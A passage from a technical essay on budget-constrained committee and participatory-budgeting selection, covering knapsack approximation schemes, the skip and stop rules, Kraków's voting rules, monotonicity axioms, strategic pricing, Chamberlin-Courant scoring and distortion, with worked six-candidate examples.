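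In participatory budgeting, a score of zero has to mean that funding a project is no better than leaving it out, and a ranking of the projects doesn't show where in the ranking that point falls. Fixing the size of the committee avoids this question, but the group then has to decide some other way how many members it wants.

### The linear relaxation

The *linear relaxation* of the integer programme is much easier to solve. It lets each x(c) be any number between 0 and 1, as if the group could elect part of a candidate. Every real committee is still allowed, so the best total in the relaxation is at least as high as the best real total.

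If candidates a to f have scores of 20, 9, 8, 4, 3 and 1, the solution of the relaxation consists of a, f, half of c and half of e. It costs 6 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 10 and has a total score of 26.5. The best committee without fractional members, {a, d, f}, has a total score of 25.

Kellerer and colleagues showed that some best solution has at most two fractional candidates. The possible solutions form a solid with flat faces in m dimensions, one for each candidate, and some corner is a best solution. At least m conditions hold with equality at a corner. The budget and the size rule account for at most two of these, so at least m − 2 candidates must have the value 0 or 1. The values add up to the whole number k, so there cannot be exactly one fractional candidate. If none is fractional, the solution is the best real committee. Otherwise, two candidates are fractional, and their fractions add up to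 1.

To get a real committee, the group can give the shared place to the cheaper of the two candidates. This never costs more than the mixture. It lowers the total score by less than the difference between the two candidates' scores, so the committee's total is within that difference of the best. In the example, e takes the place, and {a, e, f} totals 24, one point below the best. This is often good enough for a large committee whose members each contribute a small part of the total.

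A second committee turns this into a guarantee of at least half the best total. It assumes that no score is negative and that the group has first removed every candidate above the cost ceiling, who can't be on any affordable committee:

1. The first committee consists of the k − 1 whole members of the relaxed solution and the cheaper fractional candidate.
2. The second consists of the more expensive fractional candidate and the k − 1 cheapest of the others. It is affordable because this candidate is not above the ceiling.
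3. Elect whichever has the higher total.

Together, the two committees include everyone in the relaxed solution, so their totals add up to at least the relaxed total, and the better one has at least half of it. Mastrolilli and Hutter report that rounding the relaxation gives the same guarantee when at most k items can be chosen, in time proportional to the number of items.

### Getting as close as the group likes

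For any chosen error ε, an *approximation scheme* returns a solution worth at least 1 − ε times the best. It is *fully polynomial*, or an FPTAS, if its running time is polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε. *A tight 1/3–approximation algorithm and fully polynomial-time approximation schemes* (Ciccarelli and Furini, 2026) explains the classical method for the ordinary knapsack problem, which rounds the scores and then builds a table of the least cost of reaching each total score.

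The same idea works with exactly k members. Let H be the total score of the committee that is guaranteed to reach at least half the best total, so the best total lies between H and 2H. The algorithm divides every score by εH/k and rounds down to a whole number. Rounding lowers each member's score by less than εH/k in the original points, so it lowers a committee's total by less than εH, which is at most ε times the best total. No affordable committee now has a total above 2k/ε, so the table has at most about k × 2k/ε entries and the algorithm takes O(mk²/ε) time. Kellerer and colleagues' scheme for at most k items has the same running time.

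For ten places, 200 candidates and an error of 1 per cent, this comes to about four million steps, however many people vote. Filling the exact table with Borda totals from 1,000 voters could take about four billion steps.

A guaranteed percentage of the best total is meaningful only if the scores have a meaningful zero. On the original Borda totals, the worst affordable committee, {d, e, f}, has 660 points, which is 89 per cent of the best total of 740. A guarantee of 85 per cent would therefore not rule out any affordable committee. If the group first subtracts 200 from each candidate's total, {d, e, f} has 60 points and the best committee has 140, so the percentage falls to 43. A group that uses an approximation should therefore set the lowest score to zero first, although this does not change the result of an exact calculation.

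The fastest published scheme for the k-item problem is the one by Li and Lee (2019), in *A Faster FPTAS for Knapsack Problem With Cardinality Constraint*. They state that it also works for exactly k items. Apart from logarithmic factors, it takes time proportional to m + z²/ε², where z is the smaller of k and 1/ε. It treats high and low scorers differently:

1. Round the scores to a sequence in which each value is 1 + ε times the previous one. Many candidates then share a score, and the algorithm considers the cheapest of them first.
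2. For candidates who each have more than ε times the best total, use a table of least costs. The best solution can contain at most z of them, so the table stays small.
3. For the rest, use a linear relaxation. Dropping its two fractional candidates loses at most 2ε times the best total, because each of them scores so little.
4. Try the different ways of dividing the budget and the places between the two groups, and keep the best combination.

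The improvement hardly matters for ordinary committees. With 200 candidates, ten places and an error of 1 per cent, the older scheme takes about two million steps and the newer one about one million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million items, 1,000 places and the same error, the older scheme takes 10¹⁴ steps and the newer one about 10⁸.

The knapsack problem is easier to approximate without a size rule. According to *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (2025), the fastest schemes take time proportional to m + 1/ε², again ignoring logarithmic factors. Under a standard conjecture, no scheme can take much less time than (m + 1/ε)². With a size rule, the 1/ε² term in the running time of the known schemes is up to z² times as large.

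A second budget makes approximation much harder. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack* (2026) cites proofs from the 1980s that a knapsack problem with two general weight limits has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. The size rule is also a second limit, but every member uses exactly one unit of it, so the table needs only k + 1 rows. Li and Lee mention the name "1.5-dimensional knapsack problem" for this combination of one budget and a size rule.

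*An FPTAS for Budgeted Laminar Matroid Independent Set* (Doron-Arad, Kulik and Shachnai, 2023) also gives a fully polynomial approximation scheme for nested size limits. For example, a university might allow at most ten members in all, at most four from the science faculty and at most two from its physics department. These are upper limits, so a solution may have fewer than ten members.

### Folding the size rule into an ordinary knapsack

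Software for the ordinary knapsack problem has no setting for the number of items, but a group can enforce a committee size of k by adding the same large constant M to every candidate's cost and score, and k × M to the budget. A committee of k members then fits the new budget exactly when it fitted the old one, and every such committee gains the same k × M points. If M is large enough, any k + 1 candidates exceed the new budget, and any k − 1 candidates score less than every committee of k.

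Iida, in *Another E-kKP→0–1KP revised a little bit*, gives a sufficient value when all the costs and scores are whole numbers. M is the largest of these three:

- the budget, minus the cost of the k + 1 cheapest candidates, plus 1
- the total of the k − 1 highest scores, minus the total of any known affordable committee, plus 1
- zero

In the example with scores of 5 to 0, the four cheapest candidates cost 10 in total, so the first value is 1. The two highest scores total 9 and the affordable committee {d, e, f} scores 3, so the second value is 7, and M is 7. The new costs are 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, the new scores are 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7, and the new budget is 31. Any four candidates cost at least 38, which is over the budget. The best pair, {a, b}, scores 23, less than the 24 points of {d, e, f}. The software must therefore return a committee of three. The winners are {a, d, f}, {b,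 c, f} and {b, d, e}, each with 28 points.

The trick is safe only with software that finds an exact optimum. M inflates every total, so a solution close to the best in the new problem can be poor in the original one. The committee {d, e, f} has 86 per cent of the best new total but only 43 per cent of the best original one. The pair {a, b} has 82 per cent of the best new total, so software with a guarantee of 80 per cent could return it, although it has only two members and its actual cost of 11 is over the original budget. Using a larger constant and reducing the allowed error by a factor of up to about k² would restore the guarantee. But the scaled table already handles exactly k members without any added constants, so a group that accepts an approximate answer has no reason to use the trick.

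## Going down the ranking until the money runs out

Cities that let residents vote on part of their budget usually rank the projects by votes and fund them from the top down while the money lasts. They rarely search for the best affordable set. Cities differ in what they do when the next project costs more than the money left.

Under the *skip rule*, the city passes over any project that costs more than the remaining budget and continues down the list. Under the *stop rule*, it stops at the first such project. In the six-candidate example, both rules take a first, which leaves 4 of the 10 units. Candidate b costs 5, so the stop rule elects {a}. The skip rule passes over b and takes c, which costs 4 and uses up the budget, so it elects {a, c}.

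Neither set has three members. The skip rule can also elect too many. If the ranking were reversed, it would elect f, e, d and c, who together cost exactly 10. A group that needs exactly k members therefore has to add the leximax algorithm's look-ahead, which reserves enough money to fill the remaining places.

### What the skip rule optimises

The skip rule always finds the best affordable set when the better of two sets is the one containing the highest-ranked candidate they don't share. This comparison is leximax when the sets are the same size. If their sizes differ, it treats an extra member as a gain, which suits a city better than Kamwa and Merlin's version.

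To prove it, let S be the set that the skip rule elects, Y any other affordable set, and z the highest-ranked candidate who belongs to only one of them. Suppose z belongs to Y. The two sets have the same members above z, so the skip rule had taken exactly those members when it reached z. It passed over z because z and those members together cost more than the budget. But Y contains all of them and is affordable, which is a contradiction. So z belongs to S, and S is the better set.

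The proof is shorter than the one for committees of fixed size because no money has to be kept back to fill the remaining places. Adding z can fail only if z itself doesn't fit within the budget.

A city that uses the skip rule assumes that each project is worth more than all the projects below it together, as with the scores of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This assumption is hard to defend when the ranking comes from vote totals, because the city then knows how close the projects were. Suppose the budget is 10, one project costs 10 and has 100 votes, and ten others cost 1 each and have 99 votes each. Because the ranking ignores cost, the skip rule spends the whole budget on the first project, although the other ten have 990 votes in total.

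The stop rule doesn't solve this problem. It elects the same projects as the skip rule up to the first one that doesn't fit, and nothing after that, so its result is always part of the skip rule's. A city that values every project therefore has no reason to prefer the stop rule for the projects it elects. Its advantage is that no project ever loses to a less popular one. Under the skip rule, the city funds c instead of b, which ranks higher, because c is cheaper. The stop rule avoids this but leaves 4 units of money unspent. It also needs a preliminary check for projects that cost more than the whole budget, since one at the top of the list would otherwise block everything below it.

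### How Kraków counts its votes

Kraków, Poland, is a useful case because its voters rank projects instead of just approving them. In autumn 2025, 84,842 people voted in the twelfth edition of its participatory budget (Radio Kraków, 2025). Residents had submitted 1,152 ideas, of which 737 reached the ballot. The city chose 185 of them, 11 citywide and 174 for single districts, at a total cost of 51 million złoty.

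*Uchwała nr LI/1410/21 Rady Miasta Krakowa* (2021), a city council resolution, sets the rules for that vote. Each voter picks three city-wide projects and three from their own district, and within each group gives 3 points to the favourite, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. The totals determine the ranking, and a public draw settles ties. The city funds projects from the top until the pool is empty. If the money left doesn't cover the next project, the city funds the first later one that fits. Repeating this step whenever a project doesn't fit gives the skip rule.

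The ballots in the running example would not give Kraków the ranking a b c d e f. The 60 voters give 3 points to a, 2 to b and 1 to c, and the 40 voters give 3 to f, 2 to e and 1 to d:

| Project | Cost | Points | Decision with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 180 | fund, 4 left |
| b | 5 | 120 | skip |
| f | 1 | 120 | fund, 3 left |
| e | 2 | 80 | fund, 1 left |
| c | 4 | 60 | skip |
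| d | 3 | 40 | skip |

The result is {a, e, f}, which happens to have three members. The smaller camp gets its two favourites because a three-place ballot, unlike the Borda count, gives no points to a voter's lower choices. The tie between b and f doesn't matter under the skip rule, but it would under the stop rule, where f would win a place only if it came out ahead of b.

#### Limits on cost

The resolution also limits what a project may cost. A city-wide project can take at most 20 per cent of the city-wide pool, and a district project at most 40 per cent of its district's pool. These caps guarantee that the city spends most of its money. If a project doesn't fit, it costs more than what is left in the pool, so the city must already have committed more than 80 per cent of the city-wide pool, or more than 60 per cent of a district's. In the city-wide case, at least five projects must win,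 because four could use at most 80 per cent.

In the example, a cap of 40 per cent would keep a and b off the ballot, since each costs more than 4. The other four cost exactly 10 together, so the city would fund all of them whatever the votes. A cap protects small projects from large ones, but it excludes the large ones no matter how many people want them.

A cap also allows considerable crowding-out of the kind described above. The city-wide pool gets a fifth of the money, which was roughly 10 million złoty in 2025, so a single project could cost about 2 million. The minimum was 25,000, so one project at the cap could displace eighty at the minimum.

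#### Money left over

The skip rule always leaves less money than the cheapest unfunded project costs. More money can become available later if finished projects cost less than planned. In October 2025 the city published a draft of new rules, Rada Miasta Krakowa's *Uchwała Rady Miasta Krakowa w sprawie Regulaminu Budżetu Obywatelskiego Miasta Krakowa*, which kept the skip clause word for word. Under the draft, the mayor reviews the money left from completed projects by the end of June and names further projects to carry out. A city department can also ask to move its unspent money to another project in the participatory budget. The draft sets no explicit order for these further projects, so the mayor might not have to follow the ranking.

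Spending leftover money this way adds projects without removing any. Suppose a city has already announced {a, c} and then finds one more unit of budget. It can also fund f and end up with {a, c, f}. If it had known about the extra unit before the count, the skip rule would have elected {a, b}.

#### What the city changed

Residents and district councils sent in 113 comments on the draft, according to the city office's consultation report (Urząd Miasta Krakowa, *Raport z konsultacji społecznych*, 2025). One of the main complaints was having to vote for three projects in each group. The city agreed to count ballots with fewer, and in its instructions for the 2026 edition Miasto Kraków tells residents to choose one to three projects in each group.

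The change matters under the skip rule. A voter who wants only b, but must also give points to two other projects, may help a stay in first place. Funding a then leaves too little money for b.

Radio Kraków reports that the council has since adopted new rules, mainly because of a set of projects called "Piłkarskie marzenia" (Football Dreams), which paid for sports equipment for particular clubs and teams. Natalia Nazim, a local activist, put their cost at almost 10 million złoty and the number of children who benefited at just over two thousand. The cost is about a fifth of the 51 million złoty that the city awarded in 2025. Proposers must now state how many people will take part and how they will recruit them, and where necessary prove that the project is open to everyone. The minimum cost rose to 50,000 złoty for city-wide projects and 5,000 for district ones.

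These changes affect which projects are eligible. Funding the projects with the highest totals still gives an advantage to whoever brings the most supporters to the vote, even under stricter entry conditions. A later part covers a separate approach, rules that limit how much of the budget one group of voters can decide.

### Election data for testing the rules

Researchers can test such rules by rerunning real elections from Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting data. Stolicki, Szufa and Talmon (2020) describe its file format in *Pabulib*. Each election is one text file with three sections, which cover the projects and their costs, the votes, and general facts such as the budget. The ballots may be approvals, rankings, scores, or points that voters divide among projects. By 2025 the library held about 1,200 files from cities including Amsterdam, Kraków and Warsaw and from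 an online labour market, according to *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025).

Before this library existed, nearly all research on these voting rules was theoretical. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* (2023) cites only one exception, a laboratory experiment on ballot formats. The paper also introduces a software package that implements several selection rules, and a website for comparing the rules on the library's elections.

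The library suits rules that leave the number of projects open better than rules for fixed committees, since cities rarely decide that number in advance. One could test leximax or leximin on such data by setting k to the number of projects the city funded. For Kraków's city-wide vote in 2025, that means choosing 11 projects from 141. There are more than seven quadrillion possible committees, but the leximax algorithm doesn't need to list them.

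### When the budget grows

A city might expect that a larger budget never causes a winning project to lose its funding. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018) states this and similar expectations as axioms. *Limit Monotonicity* requires that if the budget limit rises by one unit, every funded item stays funded. The axiom makes an exception when some item costs exactly the new limit, because that item has just become affordable and might reasonably receive the whole budget.

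None of the three rules that try to use up the budget in the example passes this test:

| Budget | Stop rule | Skip rule | Leximax, three places | Leximin, three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | a | d, e, f | d, e, f |
| 7 | a | a, f | c, e, f | c, e, f |
| 8 | a | a, e | b, e, f | c, d, f |
| 9 | a | a, d | a, e, f | c, d, e |
| 10 | a | a, c | a, d, f | b, d, e |
| 11 | a, b | a, b | a, c, f | b, c, e |
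| 12 | a, b | a, b, f | a, b, f | b, c, d |
| 13 | a, b | a, b, e | a, b, e | a, c, d |
| 14 | a, b | a, b, d | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| 15 | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

When the budget rises from 10 to 11, the skip rule drops c to make room for b, and leximax drops d to make room for c. Leximin selects c at a budget of 9, drops it at 10, selects it again at 11, drops it at 14 and selects it again at 15. No candidate costs 7 or more, so the exception never applies in this table.

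The stop rule satisfies the axiom because with more money it goes at least as far down the same list. It does so by leaving money unspent, and with a budget of 10 it spends only 6.

No sensible rule can satisfy Limit Monotonicity when the committee size is fixed. If all k members must stay when the budget grows, and the new committee also has k members, the committee can never change. In the example, a budget of 6 allows only {d, e, f}, so the axiom would require the group to elect {d, e, f} at every larger budget, even at 15, when it could afford a, b and c. A group with a fixed number of places should therefore not treat a violation as a defect of its rule, since any rule that makes use of extra money must replace someone.

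If a rule elects the best affordable committee, a larger budget never makes the result worse by the rule's own standard, because every committee that was affordable still is. But a larger budget can cost an individual candidate their place. If a department names d as a provisional winner and then receives one more unit of money, it has to withdraw the offer or break its own rule, so it should settle the budget before it announces anyone.

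The framework's *Budget Monotonicity* has a confusing name, because "budget" there means a set of items to fund. It requires that if a winning set is part of a larger affordable set, the larger set also wins. The skip rule satisfies this because it never leaves out anything that still fits, so its result is never part of a larger affordable set. The stop rule violates it because, with a budget of 10, {a} wins but the affordable set {a, c} does not. Committees of fixed size satisfy it trivially, since no committee of three is part of another. At least one of the framework's own rules violates it, though the example given there is described as somewhat artificial.

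### When the committee grows

As the first part showed, when the budget is limited, members can lose their seats as the committee grows. In the example, leximax elects {a, c} for two places and {a, d, f} for three, so c loses its seat.

Let S be the set the skip rule elects, with j members. For any number of places k up to j, leximax elects the k highest-ranked members of S, so adding places up to j only adds members. Beyond j, adding a place can remove members. To prove the claim for k up to j, consider leximax going down the ranking. When it reaches a member of S with places still open, everyone it has already taken belongs to S, and the rest of S can fill the remaining places within the budget, so it takes the member. When it reaches someone outside S, it refuses, because that candidate doesn't fit within the budget alongside those already taken.

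A committee of j + 1 members must leave out at least one member of S. The skip rule passed over each candidate outside S because adding that candidate would have exceeded the budget, so no affordable committee contains all of S and one more person. In the example, the first two places go to a and c, which make up S, and a committee of three must leave out at least one of them.

A group can therefore run the skip rule before choosing a committee size. If the skip rule elects seven people, the group can appoint up to seven people one at a time under leximax without taking back an appointment. To appoint more than seven, it has to give up a higher-ranked person.

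Other rules can avoid unseating anyone as the committee grows, but only by planning for the largest committee from the start. In the example, {c, d, e, f} is the only affordable committee of four. To keep every earlier winner up to four places, a rule must therefore choose the winners for one, two and three places from these four. The single place must then go to c or someone ranked lower, although the group could afford a.

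### When a price falls

*Discount Monotonicity*, the framework's axiom about costs, requires that a funded item stay funded when its price falls by one unit. Every rule that elects the best affordable committee according to a fixed comparison satisfies it. If a member c of the winning committee becomes cheaper, only committees containing c become affordable, so the winner is either the old committee or a new one that also contains c. These rules include leximax, leximin and the highest total score, with any consistent way of breaking ties. By the proof above, they also include the skip rule.

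The axiom protects only the candidate whose price falls. If a costs 5 instead of 6 in the example, the budget covers c in addition to a and f, so leximax elects {a, c, f} and d loses its seat.

A price cut can also win a seat. If c asks for 3 instead of 4, leximax again elects {a, c, f}, at a total cost of 10, and d again loses. After a joins, the next member can cost at most 3, so c needs a price of 3 or less. Candidates therefore have a reason to work out, before the vote, the highest price that would still win them a seat.

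### Prices as a strategy

*Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) studies this as a game. Each project belongs to a different proposer, who chooses its cost. The proposer wants the highest cost at which the project still wins, but the project also has a delivery cost, the lowest amount for which it can reasonably be carried out. Voters' approvals don't depend on cost. In the paper's opening example, activists live in a city that has decided to hold a participatory budgeting vote. If the city had a long history of such votes, they could estimate from experience how much support their causes have.

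The study compares several selection rules because the best price depends on which rule the city uses. BasicAV, like the skip rule, goes down the list of projects by number of approvals. AV/Cost does the same but orders the list by approvals per unit of cost. Phragmén's rule and the method of equal shares instead give voters imaginary money to buy the projects they approve. A later part explains the method of equal shares.

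The standard question about such a game is whether it has an *equilibrium*, a set of prices at which no proposer would gain by changing only their own price. For the simplest rules, this question can be answered directly.

Under the skip rule, if voters don't change their ranking in response to prices, the proposer of a knows that a comes first and therefore wins at any price up to the budget of 10. In equilibrium, the proposer asks for the full 10, and nothing is left for the others.

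Ranking projects by approvals divided by cost penalizes overpricing. Suppose that x has 60 approvals, y has 40 and the budget is 10. If x is priced at 6 and y at 4, both have 10 approvals per unit of cost, and both win. If the price of x rises, y moves ahead and uses 4 units, and the remaining 6 no longer cover x. Likewise, y loses if its price rises. The same argument works with any number of projects whose prices are proportional to their approvals and add up to the budget, because a project that raises its price drops to the end of the order, where the money left covers only its old price.

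Delivery costs can change this division. If y cannot be carried out for less than 5, it gets at most 8 approvals per unit of cost. The proposer of x can then ask for up to 7.5, which also gives 8 approvals per unit. If ties go to x, it wins and leaves 2.5 units, too little for y. The city pays 1.5 units more for x than before but spends less in total, because it funds one project instead of two. Competition from y still keeps the proposer of x from asking for all 10.

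A fixed committee size also limits how much the top candidate can ask for. Under leximax, a can't ask for more than 7, because the group needs at least 3 units for two other members. If a asks for 7 and everyone else keeps their original price, the group elects {a, e, f}, and d loses its seat because of the increase. These prices are an equilibrium if the original prices are also the delivery costs. If a asks for more, it loses its seat. If e asks for more, a becomes unaffordable and the committee changes to {b, c, f}. If f asks for more, the committee changes to {b, d, e}. Candidates b, c and d could win only by asking for less than their delivery costs.

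The cheap candidates also have some bargaining power, since the group needs somebody to fill the last places. If a's price stays at 6, f can double its price to 2 and still win, and d again loses its place. The skip rule gives f no such power because no place has to be filled. Under leximin, the power belongs instead to the lower-ranked candidates who let the group avoid electing the worst one. If e asks for 3 instead of 2, leximin still elects e, because {c, d, e} costs 10 and every affordable committee without e would include f. This time b loses its place to c.

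How far these conclusions apply to real votes depends mainly on whether proposers can set their own prices, whether they know how the vote will turn out, and whether voters ignore prices. In Kraków, none of these conditions fully holds. Proposers may estimate a cost, but the city makes the final valuation and uses it when going down the ranking. Proposers still have some control over the price because they choose how large a project to propose. With 141 city-wide projects on the ballot in 2025, few proposers could have been sure of their place. Voters see each project's estimated cost on the list, so a high cost can lower a project's ranking as well as take up more of the budget.

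Kraków's results are also some evidence against the extreme case. If the most popular projects had all asked for the maximum of 20 per cent, five of them would have used up the city-wide pool. The city funded 11, so the average winner cost at most an eleventh of the pool, or about 9 per cent. Proposers may still have padded their prices by smaller amounts, and we can't tell from the number of winners alone whether they asked for less out of caution or because their projects cost less.

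## Choosing from the voters' own rankings under a budget

In the six-candidate example, f comes last in the collective ranking, although 40 of the 100 voters rank f first. Leximax, leximin and dominance therefore treat f as if every voter had put f last. Other methods skip the collective ranking and compare the affordable committees using the voters' own rankings. Some aim to give each voter a good representative, and others aim for majority support or the greatest total benefit.

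### Each voter's best member

In 1983, Chamberlin and Courant proposed judging a committee by how well it represents each voter. Under the *Chamberlin-Courant rule*, a voter's representative is the member whom that voter ranks highest, and the committee earns the points that this member gets on the voter's ballot. With Borda points, from 5 for first place down to 0 for last, the example gives these totals:

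| Affordable committee | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| a, e, f | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| b, c, f | 240 | 200 | 440 |
| b, d, e | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The collective ranking rules out {a, e, f} because d ranks above e. The 60 voters prefer d to e, but the other 40 prefer e. Under the Chamberlin-Courant rule, the third member doesn't affect the score, because a and f already give every voter their first choice. The top three candidates, a, b and c, would earn only 380 points even if the group could afford them, since the 40 voters rank all three in the bottom half.

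This way of scoring suits cases where each person uses only one of the chosen options. Lu and Boutilier, in *Budgeted Social Choice*, give as examples a company that can make only a few versions of a product and a city that can afford only a few parks. They also work out how much a group can lose by electing the top k of a collective ranking instead. With Borda points, the top k always earn at least half of the best possible total, because the candidate with the highest Borda total has at least the average total, which is half of the maximum, and each voter ranks their representative at least as high as this candidate. With other ways of awarding points, the top k may earn as little as 1/k of the best total.

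The guarantee of one half still holds under a budget if the group first removes every candidate above the cost ceiling, then counts the points among the rest and applies leximax. The elected committee then contains the candidate with the highest point total among those the group could elect.

Lu and Boutilier found smaller losses on real ballots. In the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election, 5,738 members ranked all five candidates. The voters fell roughly into two camps, academics and clinicians. The best pair had one candidate from each camp and earned 18,182 points. The top two candidates in both the Borda and Kemeny rankings came from the same camp and earned 17,352 points, about 5 per cent less.

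Finding the best committee under this rule is NP-hard even when all candidates cost the same. Lu and Boutilier prove this using the hitting set problem, which asks whether some k items include at least one from each of several lists. For each list, they create a voter who ranks its items first, followed by many unwanted candidates. A committee can give every voter a highly ranked representative only if it contains an item from every list.

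A simple greedy method repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the total score most, until the places are full. It always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best total, because a new member helps a voter less the better their representative already is. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, prove that it also reaches at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best total for k places, which is 82 per cent for ten. The Banzhaf rule instead chooses each member as if the remaining places would go to random candidates. It guarantees 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 91 per cent for ten places, and no fast method can guarantee more under a standard assumption about computation. The proof for the Banzhaf rule relies on the average score of a random committee, so it doesn't carry over to a budget, which many random committees would exceed.

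### Fixed costs and costs per person

Lu and Boutilier's general model gives each option a fixed cost and a further cost for every person who uses it. A factory, for example, pays once to set up a production line and again for each item it makes.

If only fixed costs matter, the Chamberlin-Courant rule just has to limit total cost instead of the number of members. In the example, a and f cost 7 together and earn all 500 points, so the group could stop there. If it must elect three, it can add d or e. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports a similar extension for elections in which candidates have different costs and voters approve candidates instead of ranking them.

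Costs per person can change the result. Suppose each person who uses a adds 0.1 units to the cost. The 60 voters who want a would then cost 6 units, but only 3 are left after the group has paid for a and f, so the group has to assign people to options instead of letting them choose. If 30 voters get a and everyone else gets f, the total is 350 points. Electing b and f instead gives 440 points and costs only 6 units.

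Lu and Boutilier's method for this model, SweetSpotGreedy, repeatedly adds the option that offers the most points per unit of cost. It also decides how many people to assign to each option, stopping when the extra points no longer justify the cost. With only fixed costs, it first takes f in the example, which earns 200 points for 1 unit. It then takes a, which adds 300 points for 6 units. After that, no other candidate adds points.

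They tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with random costs. With fixed costs only, the method averaged 99 per cent of the best possible total and never fell below 94 per cent. It took about two seconds, while optimisation software took almost two minutes on average to find the exact answer. When small costs per person were added, the method averaged 98 per cent.

These results are not a guarantee. Suppose 90 voters rank y first and x fifth of six, and the other 10 rank x first and y last. If x costs 1, y costs 10, the budget is 10 and no other candidate is affordable, x earns 140 points per unit of cost and y earns 45. The method takes x, so y no longer fits, and the total is 140 points instead of 450. Comparing the result with the best single candidate would avoid this mistake.

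### Committees with majority support

In 1985, Gehrlein proposed a different standard, that every committee member should beat every outsider in a head-to-head majority vote. Kamwa (2017), in *On Stable Rules for Selecting Committees*, notes that at most one committee of a given size can meet this condition, and sometimes none does. In Gehrlein's simulations, such a committee existed in 73.6 per cent of elections of two members from four candidates, but in only 35 per cent of elections of three from seven.

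A budget makes the condition harder to meet, because the only committee that satisfies it may be unaffordable. In the example, this committee is {a, b, c}, which costs 15. Every affordable committee therefore has a member who loses to some outsider.

A weaker condition requires only that no outsider beats a member, which allows ties. Several committees can then qualify, and one may be affordable. In one of Kamwa's four-candidate examples, a beats everyone, b and d tie, and both {a, b} and {a, d} qualify. A group that can afford {a, d} but not {a, b} can elect d instead of b.

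If no affordable committee qualifies, the group can choose the one that comes closest. Kamwa describes a rule that elects the committee whose members have the fewest defeats against outsiders in total. In the example, {a, d, f}, {b, c, f} and {b, d, e} tie with five defeats each. Whenever the majorities form a strict ranking, as they do here, a member's place in it determines how many candidates beat them, so counting defeats gives the same result as evenly spaced scores. Another rule compares committees by the largest majority against any member, but all ten affordable committees tie under it because every majority is 60 to 40.

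Alternatively, the group can require only that no majority would support replacing one member with an outsider if the new committee would also be affordable. When the majority preferences form a strict ranking, this is the single-replacement test for dominance, so the same three committees pass.

### An algorithm that follows majorities

*A Participatory Democratic Budgeting Algorithm* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2017) applies majority voting to whole budgets, meaning sets of any size that fit the spending limit. In its model, a voter prefers one set to another only if they rank every candidate found only in the first set above every candidate found only in the second. For example, the 60 voters prefer {a, c} to {a, d, f} because they rank c above d and f. They have no preference between {a, c} and {b, d, e} because they rank b below a but above c.

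Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Compare the candidates in pairs and put first the smallest groups that no outside candidate beats. Remove these candidates and repeat, until all are in order. Candidates in a majority cycle share a place.
2. Go down the order and add as much of each group as the remaining money allows. If several choices are possible within a group, take the one closest to last year's budget.

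The example has no cycles, so the order is a b c d e f, and the second stage is the skip rule. The result is {a, c}. No majority prefers any other affordable set to it, and it is the only affordable set with this property.

The general guarantee is weaker. If one affordable set beats all the others, the algorithm finds it. Otherwise, the result belongs to the *Smith set*, the smallest collection in which every set beats every set outside the collection. This rules out little in the example, where the Smith set contains 30 of the 32 affordable sets, all but {f} and the empty set, because voters have no preference between so many pairs of sets.

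The algorithm runs in polynomial time and handles ballots with ties or gaps. It doesn't fix the number of members. To do so, its second stage would have to reserve money for the remaining places, as the leximax algorithm does. If voters compare only committees of three in this way, majorities again leave {a, d, f}, {b, c, f} and {b, d, e} unbeaten.

### What rankings reveal about welfare

A ranking shows which candidates a voter prefers but not by how much. One approach is to assume that each voter has hidden *utilities*, numbers that measure how much they value each candidate. The usual assumption is that no utility is negative and that each voter's utilities sum to 1. A committee's *welfare* is the sum of all voters' utilities for its members.

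*Distortion*, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006, measures how much welfare a group may lose because it knows only the ballots. It is the largest possible ratio of the best affordable committee's welfare to the chosen committee's welfare, across all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 would mean that the chosen committee is certainly the best affordable one.

To find the worst case, we need to check only utilities that each voter divides equally among their top few candidates. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues prove this for single-winner elections in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026). Their proof also works for committees whose welfare is a sum, because all utilities that fit a ranking are weighted averages of these equally divided ones.

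| Committee | Distortion | Utilities in the worst case | Better committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, f | 1.78 | the 60 value a, b and c equally; the 40 value all but a equally | b, c, f |
| a, e, f | 1.78 | the same | b, c, f |
| b, c, f | 6.5 | the 60 value only a; the 40 value d, e and f equally | a, d, f |
| b, d, e | unlimited | the 60 value only a; the 40 value only f | a, d, f |

With the utilities in the first row, {b, c, f} has a welfare of 40 + 24 = 64, and {a, d, f} has 20 + 16 = 36. Every affordable committee without a has a distortion of at least 2.5, so {a, d, f} and {a, e, f} are the safest choices. This agrees with the Chamberlin-Courant rule, although welfare here counts all the members, not just each voter's favourite.

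### How much each type of ballot reveals

In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues use distortion to compare ballot types when projects have costs. Voters may rank the projects by value, or by value divided by cost. On a *knapsack ballot*, each voter submits their favourite set of projects that fits the budget. On a *threshold approval ballot*, voters approve every project whose utility to them is at least a given amount. The table shows how the worst-case distortion of the best rule for each ballot type grows with the number of projects, m.

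| Ballot | If the rule may use chance | If it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by value | at most about √m × log m | about m² |
| Ranking by value for money | at most about √m × log m | unlimited |
| Knapsack | about m | exponential in m |
| Threshold approval | at most about (log m)², with a random threshold | at most about m², with a threshold of 1/m |

Knapsack ballots do badly because they don't show what voters think of projects outside their chosen set. Suppose every project costs the whole budget and an equal share of voters chooses each one. One project may be worth as much to everyone else as their own choice, but the ballots don't show which. A rule that picks a project at random, without looking at any ballots, also has a distortion of at most m.

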